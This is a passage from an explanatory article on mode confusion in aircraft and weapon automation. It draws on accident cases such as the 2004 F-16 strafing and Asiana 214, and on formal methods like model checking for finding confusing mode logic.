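# Mode Confusion in Avionics and Weapon Interfaces, and Formal Methods for Detecting It

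## Modes, mode errors and state machines

Mode confusion occurs when the operator of an automated system believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. A mode is a setting that determines how the system responds to a given input or event, so a confused operator gives a familiar command and gets an unexpected result. Much of the research concerns airliners, whose autopilots have many modes and can change between them without a command from the pilot. Some of it uses formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking a design, to find confusing modes before an aircraft enters service. Weapons also have modes, and an accident involving an F-16 fighter in New Jersey on 3 November 2004 is simple enough to illustrate the problem.

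### The school strafing of 2004

Major Roberto Balzano of the District of Columbia Air National Guard was flying at about 7,000 feet over the Warren Grove range that night, practising attacks on ground targets. He wanted to check his position against his target by pointing a laser marker at it from the targeting pod under the aircraft. The trigger on the control stick operated both the marker and the 20 mm cannon. *Air Force releases report regarding NJ school strafing* (Dewitte, 2004) describes a trigger with two stages. A squeeze to the first stage turns on the laser, and a full squeeze fires the gun if the pilot has switched on master arm (which makes the weapons live) and selected the gun mode. Balzano had done both, and when he squeezed the trigger, the gun fired 27 rounds.

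The pod can swivel toward a target off to one side, but the gun fires only straight ahead, and the jet was not heading for the target at that moment. Eight of the rounds hit Little Egg Harbor Township Intermediate School, about four miles from the range, and at least one struck a child's desk, according to CBS News' *Pilot Blamed In NJ School Strafing*. The rounds were inert, no pupils were in the building, and nobody was hurt.

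The accident board found three causes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials release Air National Guard F-16 accident report* (2004): pilot error, a badly designed interface between pilot and aircraft, and the lack of a published safety procedure. On the pilot's error, the board wrote that Balzano "forgot that his aircraft's air-to-ground gun mode was selected and armed". He had more than 2,000 flying hours, 975 of them in F-16s. At the preflight briefing, he had also been cautioned against using the laser marker with the gun mode selected and the gun armed. Because the caution applied only in that mode, a pilot who had forgotten that the gun was armed could believe he was obeying it and still fire.

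The board's president, Colonel Kevin W. Bradley, wrote that using one trigger for both jobs "significantly increases the risk of human error". The board also disclosed that F-16 pilots had fired by accident on three other night strafing missions that year. Colonel Brian Webster, who commanded a fighter wing of the New Jersey Air National Guard, said in Fox News' *Pilot, F-16 Design Blamed in School Strafing* that one of these happened at a range in upstate New York and two at ranges in Western states, and that no rounds landed outside the ranges. If those pilots were also reaching for the marker, four trained people made the same slip within a year, and retraining one of them would have done little to prevent another.

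The board recommended changing the aircraft's software. Webster said an upgrade then going onto 600 older F-16s would prevent the same trigger from operating both the marker and the cannon. The Air National Guard also restricted when aircraft at the range could arm their weapons, and changed flight plans so that the weapons would point toward unpopulated areas.

### Errors, confusion and surprises

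Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define a mode as a system's "manner of behavior", and they describe the status of a complex system as the list of all the modes active in its parts. For the F-16's trigger that list has two entries, master arm and gun mode. Balzano's *mode confusion* was his belief that the gun was not live when it was. His *mode error* was the squeeze: an action that would have been right in one mode, taken while the aircraft was in another. The confusion could have lasted for the rest of the flight without harm if he had never touched the trigger. (The term also covers an operator who knows which mode is active but misunderstands what it does.)

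According to O'Reilly's *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the current configuration and a machine that responds to the same input differently depending on its mode. If the laser and the gun had had separate controls, Balzano's lapse of memory would have done no harm.

Balzano lacked *mode awareness*, the operator's knowledge of the current mode, what it does and what it will change to next. The board used nearly the same term, finding that he "lost awareness that the aircraft's gun was selected and armed" (quoted in Air Force Magazine's *F-16 Shells Hit School*, 2005). Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to mistaking the current mode, failing to understand how it behaves, and failing to predict what the next mode change will do. Balzano's problem was the first of these, which is the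 simplest to guard against because an operator can in principle correct it by glancing at a clear *mode annunciator* (the display that shows which modes are active or armed).

The other two matter more once a machine can change modes by itself, which a universal television remote cannot do. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, imagine someone who presses the "VCR" button to start a film, then hits "mute" when the phone rings and finds that nothing happens, because the remote is still sending its commands to the video recorder. The remote has no display to show its mode, but it changes mode only when somebody presses a mode button, so a user with a perfect memory would never make a mode error.

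Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued from their studies of airline pilots that more autonomous machines have created new types of mode problem. With a simple device, mode errors are errors of commission, because the operator has to do something to cause them. An autopilot, however, may change mode because the aircraft has reached a preset altitude or because the software is keeping the aircraft within safe limits. The operator can then err by missing the change and failing to step in. Keeping track of the machine becomes an additional task that competes with the rest of the work.

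An *indirect mode change* is one that the operator did not directly command. The automation may make it on its own, or it may be a side effect of another command. The F-16 accident did not involve one, since Balzano had armed and selected the gun himself. Degani experienced one with his car's cruise control. He had set it to 40 miles per hour in slow, rainy traffic, then pressed the gas pedal when the traffic sped up and drove about 10 miles at 60. By the time he took his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He lifted his foot to slow down on the ramp, and just below 40 the cruise control took over again. He lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which was empty.

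The jolt on the ramp was an *automation surprise*, an event in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Andre and Degani call the phrase ill-defined, and it is broader than mode confusion, because a failed sensor can also surprise an operator who knows the mode. They modeled the cruise control as a set of states and found that its switches look the same whether it is on but not engaged, or engaged while the driver overrides it with the pedal. Because the ambiguity is in the design, even a driver who understands the design completely, but does not remember the last few steps, cannot tell whether the car will keep slowing down or hold its speed.

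A weapon's mode may also determine who holds *engagement authority*, the right to decide that the weapon fires at a target. A person or a headquarters may hold it, and in some modes the machine does. In *automatic* mode the weapon fires unless a human stops it, and in *semi-automatic* mode it fires only when a human orders it to. Balzano held the authority throughout, but his confusion turned a request for a laser spot into an order to fire. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 raise the harder problem of *fratricide*, the shooting down of one's own or allied forces, by a ground-based missile system with an automatic mode. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports on one of these shootdowns, which killed a Navy pilot.

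### The F-16 trigger as a state machine

Andre and Degani drew the cruise control as a *state machine*, a description of a system as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. A *state* is one complete combination of the settings that matter, and a *transition* is the move from one state to the next when an event happens. In Dewitte's account of the F-16's trigger, two settings matter and each has two positions, so there are four states. An event occurs when the pilot operates master arm or selects or deselects the gun mode. Squeezing the trigger produces an output but does not change the state.

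| Master arm | Gun mode | First-stage squeeze | Full squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Not selected | Laser | Laser |
| On | Not selected | Laser | Laser |
| Off | Selected | Laser | Laser |
| On | Selected | Laser | Laser and gun |

This sketch omits many conditions in the real aircraft's logic, and it assumes that a full squeeze passes through the first stage and so also turns on the laser. Even so, it shows a problem that we would miss by attributing the error only to a forgetful pilot. In three of the four states, a full squeeze turns on only the marker, so nothing in those states teaches the pilot to stop at the first stage. In the fourth, how far he squeezes the trigger determines whether he only marks the target or also shoots.

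A state is *reachable* if some sequence of events leads to it from the starting state. All four rows are reachable, since the pilot can get from the first row to the last in two actions. An *invariant* is a property that is true in every reachable state. The last column shows that "The gun fires only when master arm is on and the gun mode is selected" is an invariant of this machine. This invariant also held on 3 November 2004. The aircraft did what its designers had specified, and an engineer who checked only that property would have approved the design.

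### Model checking and theorem proving

*Model checking* automatically searches all the reachable states of a state machine for one that violates a stated property. For the F-16 sketch, the search is short enough to do by hand. It starts with master arm off and the gun mode not selected. One event can either turn master arm on or select the gun mode, which gives two new states. From either of these, a second event leads to the state with both. Every further event leads back to a state already found, so the search ends. In each state, the program tries both kinds of trigger squeeze and compares the output with the property.

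The program can check the property "no squeeze of the trigger both turns on the marker and fires the gun". The first three states satisfy it but the fourth does not, so the program prints the steps that led there: master arm on, gun mode selected, full squeeze. This sequence is called a *counterexample*, and it is close to what Balzano did. It is useful to a designer because an engineer can replay the steps in a simulator or show them to a pilot.

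An engineer can repair the design in at least two ways. The software could cut off the laser whenever the gun is armed and selected, so that a first-stage squeeze in the fourth state does nothing and a full squeeze fires only the gun. The property then holds in every state, but the repair is poor because a pilot who has forgotten the gun mode will see no laser spot and may well squeeze harder, firing the gun. The other repair is to move the marker to a different control. This better fits Webster's description of the upgrade, in which one trigger can no longer do both jobs. To distinguish the two repairs, the engineer needs a stricter property, such as "the trigger never turns on the marker", which fails for the first and holds for the second. A person has to think of the property that the model checker tests, and in mode confusion that is often the difficult part.

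Four states are easy to check, but each added two-position setting doubles the number, and thirty such settings give more than a billion combinations. Modern model checkers can handle very large numbers of states by storing them in compressed form. A quantity like altitude still has too many values, so the modeller usually divides it into a few ranges, such as "below the target" and "at the target".

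*Theorem proving* avoids the list of states altogether. A person, with a good deal of help from software, constructs a mathematical proof that a property always holds, and a program checks every step. Suppose that the engineers give the marker its own on-off switch and add an interlock that keeps the marker off whenever the gun is live, meaning armed and selected. There are now three settings and eight combinations, but only seven are reachable, because no sequence of events leads to a marker that is on while the gun is live. The proof of this runs as follows:

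1. At the start everything is off, so the property holds.
2. If the pilot tries to switch on the marker while the gun is live, the interlock refuses, so that event cannot break the property.
3. If the pilot makes the gun live while the marker is on, the interlock switches the marker off at the same moment.
4. Every other event either turns something off or leaves the gun not live.

Each event therefore preserves the property, and it holds after any number of events. The argument would be just as long if the machine also counted rounds or measured altitude, so long as those numbers did not affect the interlock. But this method takes human effort, and a failed proof does not come with a counterexample, so the person has to work out whether the property is false or the argument is incomplete.

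The interlock has a drawback that this proof does not cover. If a pilot selects the gun mode with the marker and master arm on, the marker goes out even though he never touched its switch. This is an indirect mode change, like the one that surprised Degani on the exit ramp. It violates a different property, "each setting changes only when the pilot operates its own switch", and a model checker given that property would return the sequence as a counterexample.

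## How pilots lose track of the autopilot's mode

An airliner's autopilot routinely makes indirect mode changes. It may make two or three in an ordinary climb, and the pilots have to notice each one, know what it means and anticipate the next.

### How vertical modes arm, capture and revert

Most of the early experiments used the Boeing 737-300. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes its controls. Pilots direct the automation through either the *mode control panel*, which has buttons that select modes and knobs that set targets for speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, or the *control display unit*, a keyboard and small screen. On the control display unit, a pilot enters a whole route, which the *flight management system* then flies. The vertical modes, which govern climbs and descents, differ mainly in what the aircraft controls by raising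 or lowering its nose.

| Vertical mode | What the nose controls | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude hold | Altitude | The throttles hold the speed |
| Vertical speed | Rate of climb or descent | The throttles hold the speed, if the engines have the power |
| Level change | Speed | The engines go to climb power or idle, and the rate of climb or descent is whatever results |
| Vertical navigation | A computed path or a speed, depending on the type of descent | The throttles' job also depends on the type of descent |

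Suppose an aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller clears it to 10,000. The pilot sets 10,000 on the panel and selects a climb of 2,000 feet per minute. Vertical speed mode is now active, and an altitude mode is *armed*, meaning it will engage by itself when a condition is met. As the aircraft nears 10,000 feet, the armed mode *captures*, replacing vertical speed mode and easing the aircraft toward level flight. Altitude hold then takes over. The pilot gave one command, and the automation made two further mode changes. If the controller then clears the aircraft higher, dialing in the new altitude alone will not start a climb, because altitude hold is active and the pilot must select a climb mode again. Interfering at the wrong moment can also cancel a capture. On one MD-88, a small adjustment cancelled the capture and the aircraft climbed past its assigned altitude.

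A *reversion* is a mode change that the automation makes to protect the aircraft. If the pilot asks for a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the aircraft slows down. When the speed leaves its permitted range, the 737-300 switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode, which lets the rate of climb fall to recover the speed. A pilot who was relying on a climb of 2,000 feet per minute to clear traffic is then climbing more slowly than planned.

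An armed mode may also never engage. In 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747, strayed off its route with its autopilot still in heading mode, and a Soviet fighter shot it down. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, attributes the loss partly to the pilots not recognising that the autopilot had never changed to navigation mode. According to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005), the autopilot could change only if the aircraft was within 7.5 miles of its planned track, and the aircraft was never that close. The crew may have selected navigation mode correctly and assumed that it had engaged.

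On most modern airliners, the mode annunciator is a strip along the top of the main flight display that shows each mode as a few capital letters. The targets appear elsewhere, some on the panel and others on pages of the control display unit that might not be open for either pilot. To keep up, a pilot has to look at the strip after every change, recall how that mode behaves and find its target, which is hard to do in a busy descent. Aviation Today reports that researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado counted 289 rules for moving between the vertical modes of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, and that the pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. The researchers also found that some annunciations looked alike but led to very different flight paths.

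### What pilots know about the modes

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Only 15 percent replied, and pilots with complaints were probably more likely to do so, so these shares may be too high for the airline as a whole. The incidents the pilots described are more useful. Vertical navigation produced the most, 63 reports by the survey's count, and 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, most often the reversion from vertical speed to level change.

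In one report, an aircraft in vertical navigation reached the point where it should have begun its descent but stayed level. A controller had earlier stopped its climb at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then had the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

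To find out how common such gaps were, Sarter and Woods built the reported problems into an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a training simulator. Twenty volunteer pilots flew it, 14 with line experience on the 737-300 and six near the end of their training for that aircraft. An instructor played the other pilot and the controller, and an observer recorded what each pilot did and said. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had deficiencies in each of seven other tasks, most of which concerned rare events or what the automation would do next.

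The aborted takeoff is the most telling of these. During a takeoff the *autothrottle*, which moves the thrust levers, pushes them forward to takeoff power. At 64 knots it changes to a mode annunciated as "throttle hold", in which it leaves the levers alone and the pilot can pull them back. If the pilot pulls them back below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. When asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 pilots described a procedure that did not include disconnecting the autothrottle, and only three of the 16 realised the omission when asked directly. The other four mentioned it at once, though one did not know why it mattered. The pilots were only describing the procedure, and a pilot with a hand on the levers may well feel them move and hold them back. Two pilots said they would do this, but they did not know about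 the mode they would be resisting.

Five pilots expected both of the main annunciations of the takeoff roll, and five knew the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available during descent. When the simulator removed the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, its needle disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at. Some took several minutes to notice. A missing needle is hard to see, and they were evidently not checking that it was still there.

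Experienced pilots did better on some tasks. All six newer pilots failed to say what happens when the climb rate in vertical speed mode is excessive, compared with five of the 14 experienced ones. Five of the six newer pilots forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering its target, compared with two of the 14. The experienced pilots did no better on rare events, which they had rarely or never encountered on airline flights. Several said afterwards that they had not known about these gaps in their knowledge. The percentages are rough because the sample was 20 volunteers from one airline, but 16 of the 20 fell short on stopping a takeoff, which is too many to attribute to sampling.

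### What pilots look at

A pilot who knows the modes well can still miss a mode change. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment that Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois ran to find out where pilots look. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two U.S. airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that recorded their eye movements. The scenario forced them out of vertical navigation several times, and they had to re-engage it. The experimenters also artificially changed a mode annunciation on three occasions to see whether the pilot noticed.

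Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that pilots watched basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, far more than the annunciator. The pilots often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves, and they often missed changes the automation made. Sometimes they looked at an annunciation without working out what it meant for the aircraft. The sample was again 20 pilots, but the finding agrees with Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), in which pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of annunciator changes.

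Many airlines require pilots to read mode changes aloud, which should make at least one of them look at the annunciator. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of airline crews in a study of these call-outs and found that the crews kept track of the autopilot in many different ways and relied little on the annunciator. A pilot who watches speed, altitude and heading will catch most problems, because these show what the aircraft is actually doing, but may catch them late. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. The annunciator could have warned them earlier.

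Where pilots look depends largely on what they expect to see. In *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary reviewed the eye-tracking literature for NASA and concluded that nobody has identified a scanning pattern across the whole flight deck that distinguishes expert pilots. They describe monitoring as "sense making", in which the pilot predicts what an indication will read, checks it, and investigates if it differs. If so, a pilot who does not know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to check for a change, and the knowledge gaps that Sarter and Woods found would be largely the same problem as the missed annunciations. Mumaw and colleagues also report that the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring tend to divide their attention in much the same way, which wastes some of the benefit of having two pilots.

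### How often it happens on the line

These experiments were designed to provoke trouble. The best evidence about ordinary flying is a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, estimated from it that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year, few of them with serious consequences. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, add that 90 percent of the surprises led to no undesired aircraft state and that one damaged the aircraft. They expect each pilot to have a reportable event about once every three years.

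De Boer and Dekker also used the survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. One is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other, which they favour, is that pilots are trying to make sense of a complex system they understand incompletely, and are surprised when the mismatch between their understanding and its behaviour grows too large to ignore. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent said it had not changed their trust in the system. Among those who said how they discovered it, 89 percent noticed it themselves, 7 percent were warned by an alerting system and 5 percent by the other pilot. Only 12 percent gave too much trust or complacency as a cause.

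The case is weaker than those figures suggest. The survey could only collect surprises that pilots noticed, so it misses complacent crews who never found out. Pilots chose "system malfunction" as a cause far more often than any other, at 63 percent. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret this as a lack of understanding because aviation systems are very reliable. That is plausible, and it would mean that many pilots mistake a design they do not understand for a broken one, but only 19 percent chose lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. The survey also covers every kind of automation surprise, so the rate of mode confusion must be lower than three a year.

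### Air Inter 148 and Asiana 214

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach called for a 3.3-degree descent. On the A320, pilots used the same knob to set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, and a separate button switched between the two. With the angle selected, the window above the knob would have shown "-3.3". With vertical speed selected, "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

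At about 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent requires roughly 850 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at about 3,300, nearly four times that rate, and the crew did not correct it. The mode annunciator showed the active mode, and the vertical speed indicator showed the descent rate. But the controller's radar guidance had left the crew with a late turn onto the approach, and they were correcting their track and preparing to land when the descent began. Both pilots were also new to the A320, with fewer than 200 hours each on it.

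The French commission of inquiry could not establish with certainty why the descent rate was so high. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had either confused the two modes, by forgetting to press the button or pressing it wrongly, or set the wrong value. It thought a fault in the control panel highly unlikely. In the textbook version of the accident, a pilot dialled 3.3 degrees and got 3,300 feet per minute. Because the pilots died, that version is an inference from the matching numbers, though a good one, and Airbus acted on it by changing the display to show vertical speed in four digits. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have saved it whatever the reason for the descent.

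The mode's role in the loss of Asiana Airlines flight 214 is much clearer, because the pilots survived and the flight recorders captured every change. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying, an experienced captain still training on the 777, selected "flight level change", the 777's version of level change mode. This mode flies to the altitude set on the mode control panel, where the crew had already entered 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation added power and began to climb.

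The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change, this put the autothrottle into hold mode. In hold, as on the 737's takeoff roll, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot has put them, so nothing was controlling the speed. The pilot believed the autothrottle would maintain the 137 knots he had selected. The speed fell to about 103 knots before the crew tried to climb away, and the aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died.

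The annunciator had shown "HOLD" all along. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew's management of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of the speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to go around. It listed fatigue and the instructor's supervision as contributing factors, along with the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which made mode error more likely and which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The 777 had a function that could reactivate the autothrottle when the speed fell too low, but it did not work in hold mode. The NTSB concluded that this function, had it been available, would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact.

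### Drones and fighters

An operator can also change a mode by moving to a different console. On 25 April 2006, U.S. Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, an unmanned surveillance aircraft, along the Arizona border at night. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for flying the aircraft and one for operating its camera. When the flying console locked up, the pilot transferred control to the camera console.

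Each console had a lever whose function depended on the console's role. On the camera console, it adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the setting. On the flying console, the middle position shut off the engine's fuel. When the camera console became the flying console, nobody moved the lever from the middle, so the engine stopped. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground station's link so that the aircraft would follow its automatic procedure for lost contact, which was to climb and circle. With its engine off, it could only glide, and it crashed near Nogales. Nobody was hurt.

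The NTSB did not give mode confusion as the probable cause. It blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist, which required matching the levers before the transfer, and the absence of an instructor whom the agency's own approval required. It also cited repeated, unresolved console lockups and weak oversight of the programme. These findings are fair, but the checklist item existed only because the lever had two functions. Separate controls for the fuel and the iris would have made the omission harmless, just as a separate laser switch would have done for Balzano's F-16.

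On 19 May 2020, a U.S. Air Force pilot landing an F-35A fighter at night at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida left "speed hold" engaged, a mode in which the throttle keeps the aircraft at a chosen speed. The aircraft touched down at 202 knots, about 50 knots too fast and with its nose too low, and bounced. The pilot's attempts to recover conflicted with the flight control software, and he ejected as the aircraft went out of control.

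The accident board named two causes: the landing at 202 knots with speed hold engaged, and the conflict between the pilot's inputs and the movement of the tail surfaces. It also found that the pilot was tired, that a misaligned helmet display had distracted him on the approach, and that he had not learned enough about the flight control logic. The first cause is a mode error, or at least the omission of a mode change. It is harder to tell whether he was confused about the mode or had just stopped thinking about his speed, since a tired and distracted pilot could have landed too fast without any automation.

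At Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025, the aircraft changed modes while the pilot was trying to solve another problem. Water in the landing gear's hydraulic fluid had frozen, and after takeoff the nose gear jammed at an angle. The pilot spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, and on their advice made two touch-and-go landings to try to straighten the nose wheel. The main gear legs then also froze and did not extend fully, so the weight-on-wheels sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The software switched to its ground control settings in flight. The pilot could not control the aircraft and ejected safely.

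The Air Force's board blamed the frozen gear, and it also cited poor handling of the hydraulic fluid and the decisions of those on the call. Lockheed Martin had warned in a 2024 maintenance newsletter that the weight sensors could cause control problems in extreme cold. The board thought that if the people on the call had consulted the newsletter, they would probably have advised a full landing or a controlled ejection instead of the second touch-and-go. This was a dangerous indirect mode change that the people on the ground might have predicted but did not. Calling it mode confusion would be a stretch, since the pilot could have known the aircraft's mode and still lost the aircraft.

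### Design or training

Investigators of these accidents usually found fault with both the crew and the system, but the remedies compete for money. Woods and Sarter had served on a Federal Aviation Administration team that reported in 1996 on the interface between crews and modern flight decks. Designers told them that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crews' behaviour was "erratic". Training managers complained, in Woods and Sarter's paraphrase, that "they're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people". Woods and Sarter argued that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without a command while the crew's understanding has gaps and the feedback is weak. They rejected the choice between blaming human error and blaming too much automation.

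Training can fill only one of those gaps, and it does so unevenly. The pilots in the 737 simulator had learned from line flying about the situations they met every week, but little about aborted takeoffs. In a 2017 study, 202 airline pilots tried to explain five unexpected events involving aircraft automation. Depending on the event, 19 to 86 percent gave a complete and correct explanation, and they did worse when the automation was more complex. Their performance was unrelated to flying experience, experience with automation or the source of their training. If poor training were the main problem, pilots with more or better training should have done better. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of the U.S. government and industry, similarly concluded about errors with flight management systems that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training", as quoted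 by De Boer and Dekker.

A good argument for training is that the aircraft are already flying. Mumaw told an audience in 2000 that training could help in the short term, while new flight deck designs would take longer to arrive. Boeing was then writing materials to give pilots a "simple but complete" model of the automation and to explain why and when to use each mode, since existing courses mostly covered how. Mumaw and colleagues think that cycles of teaching a concept, briefing, simulating and debriefing could improve monitoring. But they conclude that telling pilots to remain vigilant will not work, because attention on a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes. Barshi recommends that controllers and other operators cultivate a "proper paranoia" about their machines, which sounds close to the advice Mumaw and colleagues doubt, but he offers it as a supplement to clear indications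 of current states, coming changes and failed changes.

The evidence seems to favour the view that the problem comes from design. The same modes confuse pilots at different airlines, and the number of pilots they confuse depends heavily on the situation. Asiana's annunciator displayed the correct mode, but a pilot had to know that "HOLD" meant the aircraft was no longer protecting his speed. A display that showed this would have helped a pilot who had missed that lesson. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019), for example, tested a main flight display that highlighted the values the active mode controls. Pilots reported a lower workload, but this is only modest support because workload is not the same as mode awareness.

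Twenty-one years after his London talk, Mumaw (2021) wrote in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that economic reasons had kept interface design from improving. A manufacturer that changes the flight deck faces certification risk and training costs, and it may lose the common type rating that lets pilots move between versions of an aircraft without fully requalifying. His Plan B is an extra display that airlines could fit to existing aircraft to show, in simple graphics, what the autopilot is doing and will do next.

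## Checking the automation's own logic for confusing mode changes

While Mumaw's display is meant for existing aircraft, designers of a new autopilot can look for confusing modes earlier, when a change costs much less. In the simplest formal method, engineers write the automation's mode logic as a state machine and search it for features that have confused pilots before. Unlike other methods, this one doesn't model what the pilot believes. It depends on the same kinds of feature confusing pilots on different flight decks, and there is some evidence that they do. The autothrottle's hold mode confused pilots in the 737 simulator long before it confused the crew of Asiana 214.

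### Six features that confuse pilots

Nancy Leveson, a researcher in software safety, and her colleagues catalogued such features in 1997, in *Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential*. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a later paper that Leveson co-wrote, list the same six:

- Ambiguous interfaces: one input has different meanings in different modes, as with the A320's descent knob.
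- Inconsistent behaviour: the automation follows a rule in most modes and drops it in another. An Airbus A330 crashed on a test flight at Toulouse in 1994 after an unexpected change to its altitude capture mode. According to Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, this was the only mode without pitch protection, which limits how far the nose can tilt.
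- Indirect mode changes, such as the autopilot's captures and reversions. In 2007, a Boeing 737-700 hit another aircraft's wake and dropped out of heading mode. Neither pilot noticed, and it strayed about 70 degrees off course, according to the captain's report in Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*.
- Operator authority limits: the automation refuses or restricts a command. In the business-jet design that Miller and Potts (1999), in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, modelled, a pilot cannot switch off the guidance display while the autopilot is engaged. The switch only hides the cues.
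- Unintended side effects: a command changes something else as well. Over Luxembourg in 1979, a DC-10 captain may have pulled a knob while setting a speed. That would have changed the autothrottle's mode, which in turn moved the autopilot from holding a speed to holding a climb rate that the engines could not sustain. The aircraft stalled.
- Lack of feedback: the automation changes what it is doing and the display does not show it. The "HOLD" annunciation on Asiana 214 is a borderline case, since it named the mode but not its effect.

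An incident can fall under several of these headings. The DC-10's loss of its speed-holding mode was both a side effect and an indirect mode change.

### From a feature to a property

To search for one of these features, an engineer first turns it into a statement about states and events. A reasonable wording for indirect mode changes is "An active mode never changes unless the pilot pressed a button or the annunciator signals the change."

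To write this in logic, call the current state *s*, the next event *e*, and the state that results next(*s*, *e*). Three terms then need definitions:

- ModeChange(*s*, *e*) is true if the active modes in next(*s*, *e*) differ from those in *s*.
- CrewInput(*e*) is true if *e* is something a pilot does, such as pressing a button or turning a knob.
- Signalled(*s*, *e*) is true if the annunciator in next(*s*, *e*) differs from the annunciator in *s*.

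For every reachable state *s* and every event *e*, the property is:

ModeChange(*s*, *e*) → CrewInput(*e*) ∨ Signalled(*s*, *e*)

The arrow means "implies" and ∨ means "or". A counterexample ends with an event that changes the active mode without any pilot action or any change in the annunciator.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe a case of this kind in a flight management system that they based on the MD-11's pilot guide. The aircraft is descending along a computed path. If it goes more than five knots over its target speed, the automation relies on the pilot to apply the speed brakes. If the speed keeps rising and is over the speed limit when the aircraft is 750 feet above the altitude where that limit begins, the automation levels the aircraft off. This is a separate mode, which ends when the speed has fallen to three knots below the limit. The annunciator does not change at any point.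 The only sign of the mode is a message on the control display unit, shown while the mode is active.

The property fails here, but it would hold if the engineer counted that message as a signal. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested telling the pilot explicitly when the descent stops and when it begins again. They did not know the MD-11's real design and invented many of the details, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence of a fault in that aircraft.

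The property also misses some confusing mode changes. The DC-10 would have satisfied it because the captain touched a knob. Catching that case takes another property, such as "each control changes only the mode it belongs to". The annunciator clause is weak too. In a 1995 simulator experiment cited by Rosenkrans, researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The annunciator displayed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots still deviated significantly from the intended flight path. An engineer could require a stronger signal. For example, Federal Aviation Administration guidance recommends that when an armed mode engages, the display should box or flash it for perhaps 10 seconds to draw attention to it. A model checker can test whether the box appears, but it can't test whether a busy pilot looks at it.

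### Theorem proving on a business jet's mode logic

NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins tried this approach on a *flight guidance system*, which compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing and calculates pitch and roll commands. The *flight director* shows these commands to the pilots as cues on the main display, and the autopilot, when engaged, moves the control surfaces to follow them. The mode logic selects the active modes, which determine which formulas, called *control laws*, the system uses to calculate the commands. Rockwell Collins built the example by simplifying several real systems for business jets and commuter aircraft, so it did not describe any aircraft in service.

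Butler and colleagues reported the first results in 1998. They built a working version of the mode logic and connected it to a mock-up of the flight deck, where pilots and engineers could press buttons and watch the modes change on a diagram. They then translated the logic by hand into the language of PVS, a theorem prover. Some of what they proved were ordinary safety properties, such as that the system is in go-around mode for roll exactly when it is in go-around mode for pitch. They had identified more than 50 such properties.

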